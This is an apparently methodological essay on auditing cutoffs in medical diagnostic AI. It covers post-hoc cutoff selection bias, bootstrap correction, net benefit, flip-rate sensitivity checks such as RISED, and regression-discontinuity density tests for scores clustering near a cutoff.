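Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging*, reviewed AI systems that look for abnormalities in brain scans. They assessed 5,734 full papers and kept 16, mainly because they required test data that included a realistic mix of patients and came from a different time or place than the training data. Even among these 16, three studies used a cutoff chosen after testing, and in another three it was unclear whether the cutoff had been chosen beforehand.

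One of the three studies with a cutoff chosen after the test data were seen used 200 scans, 25 of which showed bleeding in the skull. It reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 87%. Anyone who can see the test scores can reach 100% sensitivity by lowering the cutoff to the score of the lowest-scoring bleed, so the specificity at that cutoff is the informative number. Even if the cutoff had been fixed beforehand, detecting all 25 bleeds would be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 86%.

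The timing of the cutoff may also have affected the review's analysis. Agarwal and colleagues compared three studies that used a public set of 491 scans, called CQ500, with three that used a commercial product, Aidoc, at hospitals. The CQ500 studies had higher sensitivity and lower specificity, which the reviewers attributed to differences in the models and patients. A lower cutoff has the same effect, and the pooled analysis used the high-sensitivity operating point from each CQ500 study, although all three also reported a high-specificity one. Two of these studies had chosen their operating points after testing, and the timing was unclear in the third.

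The difference between these operating points could be large. On CQ500, a system from the company Qure.ai had a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 71.0% at its high-sensitivity point. At the other point, the same model had a sensitivity of 82.0% and a specificity of 89.5% on the same scans. If the reviewers had pooled the second point, this study would have fallen below the Aidoc studies on sensitivity. The pooled 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for detecting bleeds partly reflect which operating points the reviewers chose.

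*CARE-X* chose its cutoffs on its test images, and cross-validation changed no sensitivity or specificity by more than 0.038. This makes it unlikely that choosing the cutoffs this way greatly inflated the results at this hospital network. But the cross-validation can't measure a small inflation precisely, because each condition was present in only 2.6% to 5.2% of the 1,047 radiographs, or about 27 to 54 images. For the rarest condition, a single image changes sensitivity by 3.7 percentage points.

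Arredondo Montero found that reviewers misapply QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for bias in diagnostic studies, by recording a cutoff as prespecified when the paper only states what it was. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this error with written criteria. They answered "yes" to prespecification only if the cutoff came from training or from a product already on the market, and "unclear" if the paper didn't report its source.

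### Auditing where a cutoff came from

An evaluator should start by asking for dated evidence of the cutoff's value, such as a registered protocol, a timestamped change in the code repository, a regulatory filing or the configuration file of a released product. The evaluator also needs the date when the developer first had both the scores and the diagnoses for the test patients. These dates matter much less if an outside party held the diagnoses until the developer had submitted positive and negative calls.

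A developer can prespecify a rule instead of a number if the rule states which data it will be applied to. For example, "the cutoff that gives 90% sensitivity on the 2024 validation set" leaves nothing to decide later. "We prespecified the Youden index" leaves out the data, so the developer may have fixed the rule beforehand but used it to pick the cutoff on the test data. In the PHQ-9 experiment, every simulated study followed a rule fixed in advance, and the estimates were still biased.

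Next, the evaluator can apply the stated rule to the validation data and to the test data, and see which reproduces the published cutoff. If the published cutoff is 0.4137, the validation data give 0.46, and the Youden index on the test data peaks at exactly 0.4137, the cutoff almost certainly came from the test data. Some software puts the cutoff halfway between two neighbouring scores, so the evaluator should also check for the midpoint. A round cutoff such as 0.4 is much weaker evidence, even if it lies close to the peak on the test data.

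If the developer did choose the cutoff on the test data and no other patients are available, the bootstrap can estimate the inflation. The evaluator must repeat the selection in each round:

1. Draw a new bootstrap sample of the patients.
2. Choose the cutoff afresh on the new sample, using the developer's rule, and record the Youden index there.
3. Apply that cutoff to the original patients and record the index again.
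4. Repeat about 1,000 times, average the difference between the two figures and subtract it from the published result.

Suppose the published index is 0.62, and the index at the chosen cutoffs averages 0.66 on the samples that produced them and 0.60 on the original patients. The estimated inflation is 0.06, so the corrected index is 0.56. An evaluator who kept the published cutoff in every round would get a confidence interval around 0.62 and miss the inflation. The range of the 1,000 chosen cutoffs is also useful to check, because if they run from 0.2 to 0.7, the data can't support recommending 0.4137.

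The bootstrap correction covers only the choices that the evaluator repeats in each bootstrap sample. If the developer also tried eight models and three selection rules, the evaluator would have to include all of them. Levis and colleagues recommend considering bootstrap corrections but say that these corrections need further testing in mental health screening. Testing the locked cutoff on new patients gives better evidence. The evaluator applies it unchanged and reports the sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals before trying any alternative.

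Evaluations should report full results at every cutoff, not only the locked one. Arredondo Montero lists this among five safeguards, along with a clear statement of whether the authors fixed the cutoff in advance, a justification for it, independent validation and stricter use of bias checklists. The result at the locked cutoff tests the developer's claim. If the other results are also published, later reviewers don't have to rely on whichever cutoffs looked good.

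### A locked cutoff at another hospital

Locking the cutoff removes selection bias, but the cutoff can still work badly on patients elsewhere. Suppose System A moves to a hospital whose scanner produces slightly different images, and every score rises by 0.5. The ROC curve stays the same, but at the locked cutoff of 0.75, sensitivity rises from 77% to 89% and specificity falls from 77% to 60%. If the scanner lowered every score by 0.5 instead, sensitivity would be 60% and specificity 89%.

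Neither change reflects exploitation or a worse model. For the same reason, a rise in sensitivity at the new hospital isn't evidence of a better test. An evaluator can tell whether the problem is the cutoff or the scores by reporting the AUC next to the results at the locked cutoff. If the AUC is stable but the operating point moves, the cutoff needs adjusting. If the AUC also falls, the scores are worse at separating patients with the condition from those without it at this hospital.

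Some locked cutoffs work reasonably well at new sites. Agarwal and colleagues list three clinical tests, in the United States and Belgium, that compared Aidoc with radiologists' findings. Sensitivity was between 84% and 89%, and specificity between 94% and 96%. However, the Belgian test contained only 37 bleeds and left out 112 of 500 scans because the software could not process them in time. The similar results are encouraging for Aidoc, but they are little evidence about the many systems that nobody has tested at a second site.

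When a locked cutoff fails at a new site, the hospital has good reason to choose a new one. It should use one group of local patients to set the new cutoff and a different group to test it, and publish the locked cutoff's failed result too. The first group has to be large, because choosing a cutoff from 100 local patients, ten of them ill, would recreate the conditions in which the cutoffs chosen from PHQ-9 samples ranged from 2 to 21.

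### Whether the new cutoff is an improvement

A developer can lock a cutoff months in advance and still choose one that serves patients badly. System B's cutoff of 2.0 might have been in the protocol from the start. Whether moving from A to B helps depends on how bad a missed patient is compared with a false alarm, and net benefit puts that comparison into a formula:

net benefit = TP/n − w × FP/n

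Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients, and w is the harm of one false positive relative to the benefit of one true positive. At w = 1/9, the weight implied by ADNEX's 10% cutoff, nine false positives cancel out one true positive, whereas at w = 1 it takes only one.

| System | Net benefit, w = 1/9 | Net benefit, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.055 | −0.127 |
| B | 0.029 | 0.010 |
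| C, at A's cutoff | 0.067 | −0.115 |
| C, at B's cutoff | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Everyone called healthy | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone called ill | 0 | −0.800 |

If missing a patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, B is worth about half as much as A. If the two errors are equally bad, B is slightly useful and A is worse than having no test. C is better than the old scores at the same cutoff in both columns, because it finds more ill patients and raises no more false alarms.

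With a prevalence of 10%, adding 0.9 to each figure in the w = 1 column gives the system's accuracy, which is 77.3% for A and 91.0% for B. Anyone who calls B an improvement because its accuracy is higher is therefore assuming that a missed disease is no worse than a false alarm, which few doctors would accept for cancer.

The Youden index also contains an implicit weighting of false alarms against missed patients. It ranks cutoffs in the same order as net benefit when w equals the odds of disease (prevalence divided by (1 − prevalence)). At a prevalence of 10%, w is 1/9, which is why A scores best on the Youden index. At a prevalence of 1%, one missed patient would count as much as 99 false alarms. Developers who choose a cutoff by maximising the Youden index may never have considered whether clinicians would accept that weighting.

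Asking where the ranking flips is often easier. Among 10,000 patients, A finds about 465 more ill people than B and raises about 1,835 more false alarms, or roughly four for each extra person found. A clinic should prefer A if it would accept more than four, and B if it would accept fewer. Doctors who would accept any ADNEX cutoff from 5% to 40% are in effect accepting anything from 19 false alarms per ill person found, at the 5% cutoff, to 1.5 at the 40% cutoff. If opinions about this disease varied as much, reasonable doctors would disagree about whether B was an improvement.

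The same calculation applies to the two Qure.ai operating points. On CQ500, the algorithm detected 26 more bleeds at the high-sensitivity point and raised 53 more false alarms, or about two per extra bleed. But 42% of the CQ500 scans showed a bleed. At a prevalence of 10%, which Agarwal and colleagues use for routine practice, there would be about 13 false alarms per extra bleed, assuming that sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A radiology department could reasonably accept two false alarms per extra bleed but not 13.

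The cost weight w needs the same audit as the cutoff. A developer who has seen the results for A and B can pick a value of w that makes B win and present it as a clinical judgement. The evaluator should look for a value or range that clinicians agreed on before the test. Whether or not one exists, the evaluator should also report the value of w at which the ranking of A and B flips. If that value falls inside the agreed range, the data don't show that the new cutoff is better.

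If the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, declaring w, the harm of a false positive relative to a missed case, also settles the cutoff. The best choice is to call a patient positive when the probability of disease reaches w/(1 + w), which is 10% for w = 1/9 and 50% for w = 1. Nobody has to search the test data for this cutoff, so there is no selection optimism to correct. But patients can still be misclassified if the probabilities are poorly calibrated. ADNEX's probabilities were too low on average in the data described earlier, and a woman whose true risk is 11% but whose score is 9% would fall below a 10% cutoff that the doctors had chosen correctly.

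## How far the results move when the cutoff moves slightly

A small shift in the cutoff can change the results a great deal, even if the developer fixed the cutoff before the test for good clinical reasons. An evaluator who has the scores can check for this without new patients by moving the cutoff slightly up and down and recalculating every figure. This can also reveal a drawback that the headline figure doesn't show.

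### Choosing the step

How much an evaluator can learn by moving the cutoff a fixed step, such as 0.1, depends on how the system's scores are distributed. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) describes a classifier of CT slices with two processing pathways. On one pathway, the 242 slices with lesions had median scores between about 0.00001 and 0.001, depending on the test setting, and the highest score was 0.19. Sensitivity was 0% at a cutoff of 0.5 and would also be 0% at 0.4 or 0.6, so an evaluator who moved the cutoff by 0.1 would see no change in sensitivity even though the system had missed every slice with a lesion.

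The amount by which the cutoff is moved should match something that varies in practice. The smallest sensible step is the unit to which the displayed score is rounded, which is one point if a product shows whole numbers.

Repeat measurements usually justify moving the cutoff by a larger step. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy* tested an AI system that sorts photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or worse. For 920 women with two photographs from the same visit, the two results agreed 79% of the time. If only the top category counts as positive, 75 women (8.2%) had one positive and one negative result, even though the cutoff was the same for both photographs. An evaluator with repeat images can set the step to the typical difference between two scores for the same patient. It's best to measure that difference among patients near the cutoff,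 because *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* found that outputs for repeat images differ more near the boundaries between classes.

Differences between mammography devices can move scores even further. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial breast cancer detector, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, the mean score was 6.4 on a Philips device, 15.8 on a GE and 16.6 on a Siemens. The gap was much wider among women whose cancers the programme had found at screening, with a median score of 28 on the Philips and 75 on the Siemens. Moving the cutoff by ten points, roughly the difference in adjusted means, would therefore understate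 the device's effect on sensitivity.

If the cutoff was chosen from data, the middle 95% of the cutoffs chosen in bootstrap samples is a reasonable range to test. The free software *cutpointr* (Thiele and Hirschfeld, 2020) can be used for this. For a locked cutoff, the evaluator should resample the validation data that produced it, not the test data.

With the step settled, the procedure is:

1. Write down the step and the reason for it before looking at any results.
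2. Recalculate sensitivity, specificity, precision, accuracy and the developer's headline metric one step below the cutoff, at the cutoff, and one step above it.
3. Count the patients whose call changes, separately for the diseased and the healthy.
4. Put a confidence interval around each change.
5. Plot every metric against the cutoff, with its interval, over a few steps in each direction.

### The flip rate and the slopes behind it

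The flip rate is the share of patients whose call changes when the cutoff moves by a stated amount. If the cutoff rises from c to c′, patients who score below c stay negative, and patients who score c′ or more stay positive. Only the patients in between change, so

flip rate = share of patients with c ≤ score < c′.

All of these patients change in the same direction, so the flip rate equals the difference between the shares of positive calls at the two cutoffs. An evaluator can often calculate it from published tables without seeing any scores. On the Siemens device, the Swiss detector flagged 23.5% of mammograms at a cutoff of 23 and 12.9% at a cutoff of 37, so the flip rate is 10.6%.

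Subtracting one overall flagged rate from the other understates how many results changed if the cutoff rises for some patients and falls for others. When Blum and colleagues replaced the common cutoff of 23 with a separate one for each device, the share of mammograms flagged fell 5.9 points, from 18.6% to 12.7%. But the cutoff fell to 16 on the Philips device and rose on the other two. Adding the size of the change on each device, so that increases and decreases don't cancel, shows that the result changed for about 7.6% of mammograms.

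Some papers use similar names for other quantities. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) defines an "empirical decision flip rate" for a single patient as the share of pairs of retrained models that classify that patient differently at a fixed cutoff. If 30 of 100 retrained models classify a patient as positive, 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs differ, so the rate is 42%. This rate measures the instability of training and doesn't involve moving the cutoff.

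Splitting the flips by disease status shows what happens to the other metrics. When the cutoff rises, sensitivity falls by exactly the share of diseased patients whose scores lie between the two cutoffs, and specificity rises by the corresponding share of healthy patients. For a very small step, these shares depend on how densely the scores are packed at the cutoff. If f_D and f_H are the densities of diseased and healthy scores, meaning the share of each group per unit of score, then

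change in sensitivity per unit = −f_D(c)

change in specificity per unit = f_H(c).

At System B's cutoff of 2.0, the densities f_D and f_H are 0.352 and 0.054. Raising the cutoff by 0.1 should therefore lower sensitivity by about 3.5 points and raise specificity by about 0.5 points. The exact changes are 3.4 and 0.5 points, because the densities change slightly between the two cutoffs.

### Why a stable headline figure proves little

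Raising System B's cutoff from 2.0 to 2.1 changes the call for only 0.8% of patients and increases accuracy from 91.0% to 91.1%. Its developer could present this to the evaluator as evidence of stability. System A looks much less stable under the same test.

| Effect of raising the cutoff by 0.1 | A (0.75 to 0.85) | B (2.0 to 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy | +2.3 points | +0.1 points |
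| Sensitivity | −3.1 points | −3.4 points |
| Specificity | +2.9 points | +0.5 points |
| Precision | +1.9 points | +2.9 points |
| Youden index | −0.002 | −0.029 |

B's accuracy is steady because two changes almost cancel. Among 10,000 patients, the higher cutoff removes 44 false positives and adds 34 missed cases. The flip rate includes all 78 changed results, while accuracy reflects only the net gain of 10 correct calls. At the lower cutoff, B found only 309 of the 1,000 ill patients, so the 34 added misses are one in nine of the cases it used to find.

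The cancellation occurs because, with prevalence π, accuracy changes at the rate (1 − π)f_H(c) − πf_D(c), which is zero at the cutoff where accuracy peaks. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* derives the same condition for an animal trying to earn the most rewards. The animal's best criterion is where the two distributions cross after each is weighted by its frequency and reward. In the running example, accuracy peaks at a cutoff of about 2.21. Raising the cutoff by 0.1 from there lowers accuracy by 0.02 points and sensitivity by 3.0 points.

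A developer who picks a cutoff to maximise accuracy has therefore put it where small shifts hardly change accuracy. An evaluator who varies the cutoff and checks only accuracy will find an exploited cutoff stable, and will probably prefer B to A. The same problem occurs with other metrics. A's cutoff maximises the Youden index, so A's index barely moves while its accuracy changes by 2.3 points.

The remedy is to report sensitivity and specificity on both sides of the cutoff, whatever the headline metric is. The overall flip rate is not enough, because most of the patients it covers are healthy when a disease is rare. B's overall flip rate is 0.8%, but the rate is 3.4% among diseased patients and 0.5% among healthy ones. Dividing the flips by the number of positive calls is also useful. B makes 513 positive calls in 10,000 patients, and 78 of them, or 15%, become negative when the cutoff moves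 by 0.1.

When scores take many distinct values, Thiele and Hirschfeld expect the true curve of a metric against the cutoff to be quite smooth, so a sharp peak spanning only a few patients' scores is probably noise. If the published cutoff sits on such a peak, the developer has probably fitted it to a handful of cases, producing the selection optimism that locking the cutoff prevents.

An evaluator can fit a smooth curve to the metric's values across cutoffs and measure how far the published figure lies above it. In Thiele and Hirschfeld's simulations, cutoffs chosen from a smoothed curve or by averaging over bootstrap samples did better than those chosen at the raw maximum. Smoothing with generalised additive models, a flexible form of regression, outperformed smoothing splines and usually needed no tuning, which leaves an analyst fewer choices to exploit.

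### A cutoff that held on one dataset and failed on another

In *Deep learning for fluorescence confocal microscopy image interpretation in radical prostatectomy*, Fang, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained a model to help surgeons removing a cancerous prostate by detecting tumour in microscope images of the organ's surface. Tumour there would mean that the surgeon had left some cancer behind. They fixed the cutoff at 0.5 in advance and tested the model on 57 images from the study that supplied its training data and 46 from a separate trial. They also published results at five cutoffs, from which the underlying counts can be calculated.

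| Cutoff | Internal: tumours found (of 8) | Internal: false alarms (of 49) | External: tumours found (of 23) | External: false alarms (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 26 | 23 | 23 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 5 | 23 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 21 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 changed nothing on the internal images but cut sensitivity from 0.913 to 0.391 on the external ones. Twelve of the 23 external tumour images and six benign ones scored between the two cutoffs, a flip rate of 39%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 instead would have raised the number of false alarms from six to 20.

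Fang and colleagues had only 31 tumour images in both test sets combined, so one image changes sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points in the internal set and 4.3 in the external set. *CARE-X* left one condition out of its cross-validation on the grounds that 38 positive images were too few for a stable cutoff.

The drop on the external images is still too large to blame on chance. The change in sensitivity is the share of diseased scores between the two cutoffs, so an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion applies. For the external set, where 12 of 23 tumour images fell between the cutoffs, the interval runs from about 31% to 73%. The internal result is much less informative than it looks, because finding none of eight tumour images between the cutoffs is compatible with a true share as high as 37%. If the two sets had the same distribution of tumour scores, a split at least this uneven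 would arise about 1% of the time. These calculations treat every image as independent, but some came from the same patient, so the real uncertainty is greater.

All 46 external images scored at least 0.3 and below 0.7, so moving the cutoff by 0.1 covers a quarter of that range. The training method included label smoothing, which may have contributed to the narrow range because it discourages a model from giving scores close to 0 or 1.

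Of the 21 tumours found at a cutoff of 0.5, 12 scored below 0.6, so most of the correct detections were borderline. This weakens the reassurance that Fang and colleagues took from the external false positives being borderline too. They give the scores of those false positives as 0.39 to 0.55, but a benign image that scored 0.39 would not be a false positive at a cutoff of 0.5, so either the range or its label must be slightly wrong.

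The team used the software's default cutoff, did not try to optimise it, and published the table that reveals the problem, so none of this suggests cutoff exploitation. But a hospital whose microscope lowered every score by 0.1 would see a sensitivity of about 39% at the same cutoff, and it could not have learned this from the internal results.

### RISED and its 10% pass mark

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) turns the flip rate into a pass-or-fail test. It is a set of checks for medical AI before deployment, covering stability when the same patient's data are coded differently, performance across subgroups, response to cutoff shifts, agreement with clinical need, and practical matters such as speed. For the main statistical measures, a system passes if the whole 95% bootstrap interval lies on the right side of a limit and fails if the whole interval lies on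 the wrong side. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

The cutoff check calculates the flip rate for moving from a reference cutoff of 0.5 to each of 17 cutoffs from 0.10 to 0.90, and requires the largest flip rate to be at most 10%. A companion check requires that at most 15% of patients score within 0.05 of the reference cutoff.

The team trained XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, on one synthetic dataset and six real ones, holding back a fifth of each for testing.

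| Dataset and outcome | Test cases | AUC | Largest flip rate (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients, adverse event | 2,000 | 0.961 | 19.9% (18.3–21.7) | Fail |
| UCI Heart Disease, 1989 | 61 | 0.867 | 34.4% (22.8–45.9) | Fail |
| Diabetes 130, hospital readmission | 19,899 | 0.636 | 49.1% (48.5–49.8) | Fail |
| NHIS 2024 survey, heart disease | 1,950 | 0.836 | 22.5% (20.5–24.3) | Fail |
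| NHIS 2023 survey, diabetes | 5,423 | 0.839 | 32.5% (31.2–33.7) | Fail |
| NHANES 2021–2023 survey, diabetes | 820 | 0.964 | 9.8% (7.8–11.6) | Inconclusive |
| BRFSS 2024 survey, heart disease | 8,978 | 0.767 | 64.2% (63.2–65.2) | Fail |

The sweep covers large shifts in the cutoff, so six failures in seven are less alarming than they sound. The flip rate can only grow as the cutoff moves away from 0.5, so it is always highest at 0.10 or 0.90. A model therefore passes only if no more than a tenth of patients score between 0.10 and 0.50, and no more than a tenth between 0.50 and 0.90.

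Many good models would fail that test just because they give intermediate scores. Suppose a model correctly assigns a 5% risk to half its patients and a 15% risk to the other half. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.10 flips the results of half the patients, although moving it anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9 flips none. Converting the scores in the running example to accurate probabilities gives a largest flip rate of 25% for System A and 16% for System C. C's lower rate reflects its better separation, but both systems would fail.

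The BRFSS result is probably another case of this. About 21% of those respondents had heart disease, and the 2024 survey had dropped questions on blood pressure and cholesterol, two strong predictors. A model with weak information should give most people a risk between 10% and 50%. Bellibatlu and colleagues write that nearly two thirds of patients would be reclassified if the cutoff moved anywhere in the range, but that figure (64.2%) applies only to the most extreme move. All six real datasets passed the companion check, so the scores were not crowded around 0.5.

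Bellibatlu and colleagues use a wide sweep because hospitals routinely retune cutoffs after deployment, and standard evaluations don't report how many patients this reclassifies. Their concern is fair, since clinicians' preferred cutoffs can vary as widely as they do for ADNEX. They describe the 10% limit as a starting value that users should recalibrate, and they base it on their view that reclassifying more than a tenth of patients is a substantial change.

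Their software also reports the largest flip rate for cutoffs between 0.30 and 0.70, a band they call clinically realistic. The choice of band can change whether a model passes. On the synthetic data, the flip rate exceeded 10% only at cutoffs of 0.25 or lower and 0.80 or higher, so the model would stay within the limit on the narrower band. When the cutoff moved by 0.05 in either direction, the flip rates were 2.0% and 1.6%, and the team calls the model locally robust.

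For a cutoff audit, the useful parts of RISED are those local figures and the changes in sensitivity and specificity, although the latter don't affect whether a system passes. Flip rates are risky to compare between systems, even for small steps, because they depend on how each system spreads out its scores. On the synthetic data, logistic regression and a random forest had almost the same AUC (0.963 and 0.955), but their largest flip rates were 18.6% and 30.6%. A product that gave every patient a score of exactly 0 or 1 would have a flip rate of zero throughout the sweep and pass, however many patients it misclassified.

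## Clustering of scores near the cutoff

Moving the cutoff shows how many patients score close to it, but not why they score there. If a developer has tuned a model to do well at one known cutoff, the scores may pile up on one side of it. An evaluator can look for such a pile in a plot and test for it, although scores also cluster for many innocent reasons.

### How tuning moves borderline scores

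Suppose a developer keeps adjusting System A to improve its accuracy at the cutoff of 0.75. An ill patient who scores 0.74 is a missed case, and one who scores 0.76 is a correct call. Raising an ill patient's score from 0.76 to 0.95 doesn't improve accuracy, and neither does raising it from 0.1 to 0.6. The easiest gains come from ill patients who score just below the cutoff, and the developer has no reason to raise their scores further once they pass it.

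In an extreme case, the developer tunes on the test set itself, which has 1,000 ill and 9,000 healthy patients. About 29 of the ill patients score just below the cutoff of 0.75, between 0.65 and 0.75, and about 261 of the healthy patients score just above it, between 0.75 and 0.85. If tuning moves each of these 290 scores by 0.1 across the cutoff, sensitivity and specificity both rise from 77.3% to 80.2%.

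Moving the cutoff alone cannot explain a rise in both figures. But the AUC rises only from 0.856 to 0.857, because the order has changed only among patients who score between 0.65 and 0.85. If the system had reached 80.2% on both figures by separating the two groups better across the whole range, its AUC would be about 0.885.

A model can sort borderline patients this well only if it has learned a real difference between them or has in effect memorised their diagnoses. If it has memorised them, the gain will disappear on new patients. A cruder adjustment would shift the scores of ill and healthy patients alike. For example, subtracting 0.1 from every score between 0.75 and 0.85 classifies patients the same way as raising the cutoff to 0.85, and hardly changes the AUC.

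### Plotting the scores

The evaluator should ask for the unrounded scores and draw two histograms, one for ill patients and one for healthy patients, with the cutoff marked on both. Van Calster and colleagues' list of essential items includes a plot of this kind. One bin has to start exactly at the cutoff and include patients with that score, because they count as positive. A bin containing patients from both sides would blur any jump in the counts, and a smoothed curve drawn through the cutoff can also hide one.

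Each group needs its own histogram because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in a combined one. The table shows the same tuning of System A on a test set with 1,000 patients in each group.

| Patients | Scores from 0.65 to 0.75 | Scores from 0.75 to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, before tuning | 29 | 31 |
| Ill, after tuning | 0 | 60 |
| Healthy, before tuning | 31 | 29 |
| Healthy, after tuning | 60 | 0 |
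| Everyone, before tuning | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone, after tuning | 60 | 60 |

A single histogram of all 2,000 patients would look the same before and after at this bin width.

### The measure W

Bellibatlu and colleagues summarise crowding in one number, W, which is the share of patients whose score lies within a distance δ of the cutoff:

W = share of patients with |score − cutoff| ≤ δ.

W, the share of scores within δ of the cutoff, is almost exactly the share of classifications that would change if the cutoff moved from δ below its current value to δ above it. RISED's 15% limit applies to W at δ = 0.05. On the team's synthetic data, W was 3.6%.

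Bellibatlu and colleagues give a reason for their 10% limit on the flip rate but none for the 15% limit. For comparison, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would give a W of 10% for most cutoffs.

W is also poorly suited to detecting a push across the cutoff. In the tuning example, W for δ = 0.1 stays at 6.0% because every score that moves remains within 0.1 of the cutoff. A high W more often reflects a weak model. If half the patients are ill and a model has no useful information about any of them, the correct score for everyone is 0.5, and W at a cutoff of 0.5 is 100%. Bellibatlu and colleagues likewise interpret scores compressed around the cutoff as a sign of poor discrimination, and recommend adding better predictors.

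### Testing for a jump at the cutoff

Economists have a more suitable test, developed for a different problem. Many public programmes admit people whose score on some index passes a cutoff. In a regression discontinuity study, researchers estimate the programme's effect by comparing people just above the cutoff with people just below, who should otherwise be alike. The comparison can fail if people can manipulate their own scores to pass the cutoff. In *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2007; journal version 2008), McCrary reasoned that such manipulation would leave surprisingly many people just past the cutoff and surprisingly few just short of it.

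McCrary's test starts from a histogram with narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff. It fits a smooth line to the bin heights on each side separately and compares the heights of the two lines at the cutoff. McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives and found no jump at 50% in the distribution of the Democratic vote share. There was strong evidence of manipulation in votes on bills within the House, where members can trade promises and see whether colleagues keep them.

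Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, estimate the density without sorting scores into bins. Their method fits a curve to the cumulative share of scores on each side of the cutoff and uses its slope at the cutoff as the density, so the analyst chooses only how far from the cutoff to look. They tested a poverty index that the US government used in 1965 to pick the 300 poorest counties for help in applying to the federal Head Start programme. They found no evidence of a jump in density at the cutoff (p = 0.61 in one of their recommended versions), as expected, because federal officials had calculated the index from the 1960 census.

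The version that is easiest to apply to a diagnostic system comes from Bugni and Canay (2018), in *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics*:

1. Take the q scores nearest the cutoff.
2. Count how many are at or above it.
3. Calculate how often q tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven.

Suppose that, of the 50 ill patients who score nearest the cutoff, 12 score below it and 38 at or above it. If X is the number of heads in 50 tosses, then

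p = 2 × P(X ≤ 12) = 2 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0003.

A split this uneven would be very unlikely if ill patients were equally likely to fall on either side. By contrast, *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) applies a similar test to US Senate elections and finds 16 cases below the cutoff and 25 above, which gives a p-value of 0.211.

The coin-toss calculation requires the density of scores to be nearly level around the cutoff. Bugni and Canay show that the test is exact when the density is symmetric about the cutoff, and they warn that it becomes unreliable where the density is very steep or very low. System B's cutoff lies where the density falls steeply. Of 9,000 healthy patients, about 119 score within 0.2 below the cutoff and 80 within 0.2 above it, which gives a p-value of about 0.007 even though the density has no jump. Within 0.05 of the cutoff, the expected counts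 are 26 and 23, and the test no longer gives a false alarm.

The evaluator can also allow for the slope by using a weighted coin. If a smooth curve fitted to scores further away predicts that 60% of the 50 ill patients should fall above the cutoff, the probability of 38 or more doing so is about 0.013. That is still suspicious, but much less so than the 0.0003 obtained with a fair coin.

With small samples, the test can miss real clustering. In System A, only about 6% of ill patients score within 0.1 of the cutoff, so a test set with 100 ill patients would have about six in that range. All six would have to fall on the same side for p to drop below 0.05. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, the Senate split of 16 to 25 is compatible with a density about three times as high above the cutoff as below.

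Fitzgerald (2024) argues that researchers should instead test whether they can rule out a jump in density at the cutoff large enough to matter. He ran 45 such tests on data from 36 published regression discontinuity studies. In over 44% of the tests, he could not rule out a density 50% higher just above the cutoff than just below it. An evaluator of a diagnostic system could do the same by setting the largest tolerable jump in advance and checking whether the confidence interval excludes it.

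None of these papers applies a density test to the scores of a diagnostic AI system. The closest medical example is in *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023), which studies HIV patients who qualified for treatment if their CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, was below 350. Patients with counts between 346 and 354 were split almost evenly, with 62 below the cutoff and 58 at or above it. But a CD4 count is a laboratory measurement that nobody has tuned to an accuracy target. The test still needs to be tried on real diagnostic systems to find out how often it would detect cutoff exploitation and how often it would flag a system where none had occurred.

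### Clusters that come from the scale

Clustering depends on the scale a system uses to report its scores. On System A's original scale, 3.0% of patients score within 0.05 of the cutoff (W). If the developer converts the scores into accurate probabilities of disease, the cutoff moves from 0.75 to 0.10 and W rises to 25%. Every patient keeps the same rank and the same call, so the ROC curve is identical. The same conversion raises System B's W from 0.8% to 2.3%. System A would fail the 15% limit if it were applied to probabilities, and System B would pass.

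Rescaling scores can create a jump in their density at the cutoff if the rescaling has a kink there, but not if it is smooth. For example, if a product displays scores above the cutoff at a third of their original spacing, the density there triples, and an even split among the 50 patients nearest the cutoff becomes roughly 12 below and 38 above.

Using ranks avoids this problem. The evaluator sorts patients by score, takes equal numbers from just below and just above the cutoff, and compares the share of each group who are ill. In System A, where one patient in ten is ill overall, this share is also about 10% at the cutoff and rises gradually through it. After the extreme tuning, it jumps from 0% just below the cutoff to 100% just above. Cruder tuning that moves ill and healthy patients together would not produce such a jump, but its operating point would lie on the old ROC curve. To compare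 W between two systems, the evaluator should first recalibrate both to probabilities on a separate set of patients, using the same smooth method.

### Innocent causes

Rounding can produce a large jump in the number of patients at the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.75, 50 patients have scores spread evenly from 0.725 to 0.775, and the software rounds to the nearest 0.05. All 50 then score exactly 0.75 and count as positive, so an evaluator who counts patients within 0.02 of the cutoff finds none below it and 50 at or above it. If unrounded scores are not available, the evaluator should compare the same number of rounding steps on each side, such as everyone at 0.70 with everyone at 0.75.

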